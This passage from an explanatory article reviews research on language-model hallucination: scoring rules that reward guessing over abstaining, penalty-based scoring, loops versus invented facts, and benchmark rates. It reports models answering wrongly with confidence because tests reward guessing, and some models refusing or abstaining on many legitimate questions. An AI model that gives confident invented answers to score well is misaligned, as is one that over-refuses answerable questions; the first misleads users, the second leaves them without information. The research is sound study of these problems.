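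The usual scores for speech and translation similarly favor guessing over empty output. An empty transcript of a ten-word sentence has a word error rate of 100%, while ten guessed words with one in the right place have a rate of 90%. An empty translation gets a BLEU score of zero. Ordinary test sets contain few or no inputs for which an empty output would be correct.

The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers nearly every question and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

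They propose stating a penalty in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. For a model with a probability p of being right, the expected score of an answer is

$$p - (1 - p)L$$

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with an equivalent version of this scoring that gives points for abstaining. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties equivalent to 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero, which is worse than a program that always abstains. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the answers given were wrong.

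They also tested a remedy in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. (Koenecke and colleagues found Whisper's invented text in much the same way, by comparing two runs.) Under ordinary scoring, the remedy reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who wanted the highest accuracy would reject it. When the scoring rule was stated, models using the remedy did better at every penalty.

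This trial shows which choice a scoring rule rewards, but not whether public tests caused the models to guess. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models to do well under different scoring rules. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Rewards can therefore change how often a model guesses, whatever part public tests played.

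Researchers disagree about whether some hallucination is unavoidable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that theoretical limits and imperfect data guarantee a baseline rate, which scoring then amplifies. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of work by Kalai and colleagues, says that a model can always abstain. Much of the disagreement is about what the model has to do. A program that answers from a fixed list of facts and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, but few people would want to use it as a chatbot.

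Another objection, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, is that the 2024 version of the theory counts a statement as a fact only if it belongs to the type of documents the model learns from. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate by stating a truth that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 version allows any definition of an error but assumes that the training text contains no errors. It also considers only plausible statements, so it leaves out repetition loops.

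### Questions about things that don't exist

Google Translate produced its strangest sentences from strings unlike anything in its training data. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is a question about something that doesn't exist. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 made-up species names and told them they could answer "NA". Overall, 33.6% of responses classified the species anyway. The rate was 0.5% for GPT-5-nano and 92% for a small Llama model, so unfamiliar input doesn't have to produce invented output.

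The wording of a question also affects how often models hallucinate. In *PhantomBench* (2026), models hallucinated 33.4% of the time when asked what an invented term meant, but 16.2% when asked whether it existed. Asking what a term means presupposes that it has a meaning, much as setting Google Translate to Somali presupposes that the input is Somali.

Chatbots can also hallucinate when the input is familiar. A question about a birthday looks like thousands of others, and the model lacks only the answer. In the Karpathy example, the name's familiarity seems to have caused the failure.

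### Are loops and inventions the same fallback?

*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) proposes that loops and hallucinations are both fallbacks, behaviours that appear when a model lacks the knowledge to continue correctly. It also describes a third fallback, degenerate text, which rephrases earlier sentences or follows a fixed pattern without exact repetition.

The researchers often asked models for more facts than exist, so that the models would run out of correct answers. One prompt begins a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. They wrote 95 questions of this type and took 100 list questions from an existing collection, then replaced the subjects of some questions with invented names. They also had models write biographies of people at five levels of fame. They classed the first mention of each fact as correct or hallucinated, and any later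 mention as a repetition.

They tested models from the Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, mostly with greedy decoding. Pythia allows the cleanest comparison because its developers trained all eight sizes on the same data and saved copies of each model throughout training.

Larger models gave more correct answers and repeated themselves less, but they also invented more. For questions about made-up names, hallucinations rose from about 15% of answers in Pythia models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. Even when the prompts no longer asked for 25 items, average repetitions fell from 16.4 to 9.7 as the models grew, while hallucinations rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

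Longer training had the same effect. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters mainly repeated itself early in training, and later produced more correct facts and more invented ones. Training on instructions also tended to replace repetition with invention. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was an exception, and often stopped early or changed the subject.

With random sampling, raising the temperature made a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model repeat itself less, but it also hallucinated more and gave fewer correct answers. Asking models to list only facts they were sure of didn't help much either, and nearly all the instruction-trained models hallucinated more when given this instruction.

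The same order appeared within individual outputs, where a model usually began with correct facts, went on to invented ones and ended by repeating itself. The order differed significantly from random for every combination of model and dataset tested (p < 10⁻⁸).

Part of that order follows from the method. The first item in a list can't count as a repetition, and correct answers run out after five colours. Loops also sustain themselves, so they will often come last even if uncertainty doesn't grow. The comparisons between model sizes and training stages are better evidence because they don't depend on the order of the list.

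Whisper partly fits this pattern. The small version looped more than large-v3 when parts of the audio were missing, while large-v3 invented text more often over street sounds. But in Glazer and colleagues' experiment with unfinished encoder vectors, the first fluent inventions appeared at earlier layers, and loops became common at later ones, where the encoder had processed the speech more fully. If Whisper fell back on loops when it was most uncertain, one would expect them at the earlier layers.

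Other evidence suggests that loops don't require uncertainty. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), a language model trained on financial text looped on all 27 synthetic test inputs, although it had copied most of the repeated figures correctly from the input. These inputs closely resembled its training data, and it rarely looped on real documents. The researchers attribute the loops to over-fitting to an output format. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) likewise argues that distinct mechanisms sustain repetition.

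Loops also occur outside tests designed to cause them. *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents one from Gemini 2.5 Pro in a programming tool. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found repetitive or incoherent text in 6.8% of outputs when models ran without their usual chat formatting. Rates ranged from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen.

Nobody appears to have repeated Ivgi and colleagues' full experiment on newer models. The experiment also left open whether the pattern holds when output must follow a source, as in translation and transcription. The results support a link between lack of knowledge and both failures in text-only models, but they don't show that every loop has the same cause.

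### How often do current chatbots hallucinate?

As with Whisper, the hallucination rate for chatbots depends on the test. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) looks for nonexistent software packages that models name. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asks about people, places and other entities and separates wrong descriptions from abstentions. *HalluHard* (2026) uses difficult conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming.

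| Test | What the reported rate covers | Lowest and highest rates |
|---|---|---|
| *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* | Invented packages, as a share of all packages named | 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) |
| *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* | Classifications of made-up species | 0.5% (GPT-5-nano) to 92% (Llama-3.2-3B) |
| *PhantomBench* | Failures to reject invented terms and names, six main models | 7.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 73.3% (Gemma 3) |
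| *HalluHard* | Average hallucination rate over four subjects | 30.2% (Claude Opus 4.5 with web search) to 85.1% (GPT-5-nano) |

GPT-5-nano did best on the invented species and worst on the difficult conversations. A model can be good at rejecting a made-up name and still invent details about a real subject, so no single number describes how often it hallucinates.

Refusals can also change the ranking. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest share of responses containing an invented package, 2.15%, but it refused 31.51% of the prompts. Excluding refusals raises that share to about 3.1%. Among the packages it named, the share that were invented was the highest of any model.

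Some hallucination rates are calculated without counting the correct answers. The website Live in the Future reports second-hand that GPT-5.5 had 57% accuracy and an 86% hallucination rate on a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. These figures add up to 143%, so they can't both be shares of all questions. If the 86% is a share of only the questions GPT-5.5 didn't answer correctly, the model gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions. A reader could easily mistake the 86% for the chance that any given answer is false.

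### Where the comparison breaks down

An empty transcript is the correct output for silence, but "I don't know" is often a poor answer from a chatbot because the person still lacks the information. In KGHaluBench, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of entities correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%, because Llama abstained far more often. Other models abstained even more, and GPT-5-mini declined about half the questions. PhantomBench found that models that abstain on invented concepts tend to abstain more on real ones.

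A better method for deciding when a model should answer can improve both sides of this trade-off. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small program to make that decision from the model's internal signals. Its decisions were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those based on Δ, with 2.5 times fewer unnecessary abstentions.

A chatbot can also search for evidence, whereas Whisper has only the recording. In HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate fell from 60.0% to 30.2% with what appears to be web search (labeled "WS" in the table), though its rate on programming rose slightly, from 25.7% to 29.0%. A chatbot that searches can still misreport the page it finds, as a translation can misreport its source, or faithfully report a page that is wrong.

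Chatbots can also repeat false claims from their training data, such as a popular myth that appeared on thousands of web pages. In that case the model has evidence for its answer, but the evidence is wrong. This has no real counterpart when a speech-to-text system invents a sentence over silence. The closest case is a caption paired with the wrong audio in the training data, though the caption itself may be true. Asking a chatbot the same question twice can expose an invented birthday because the date tends to change, but a model that has learned a myth is likely to repeat it.
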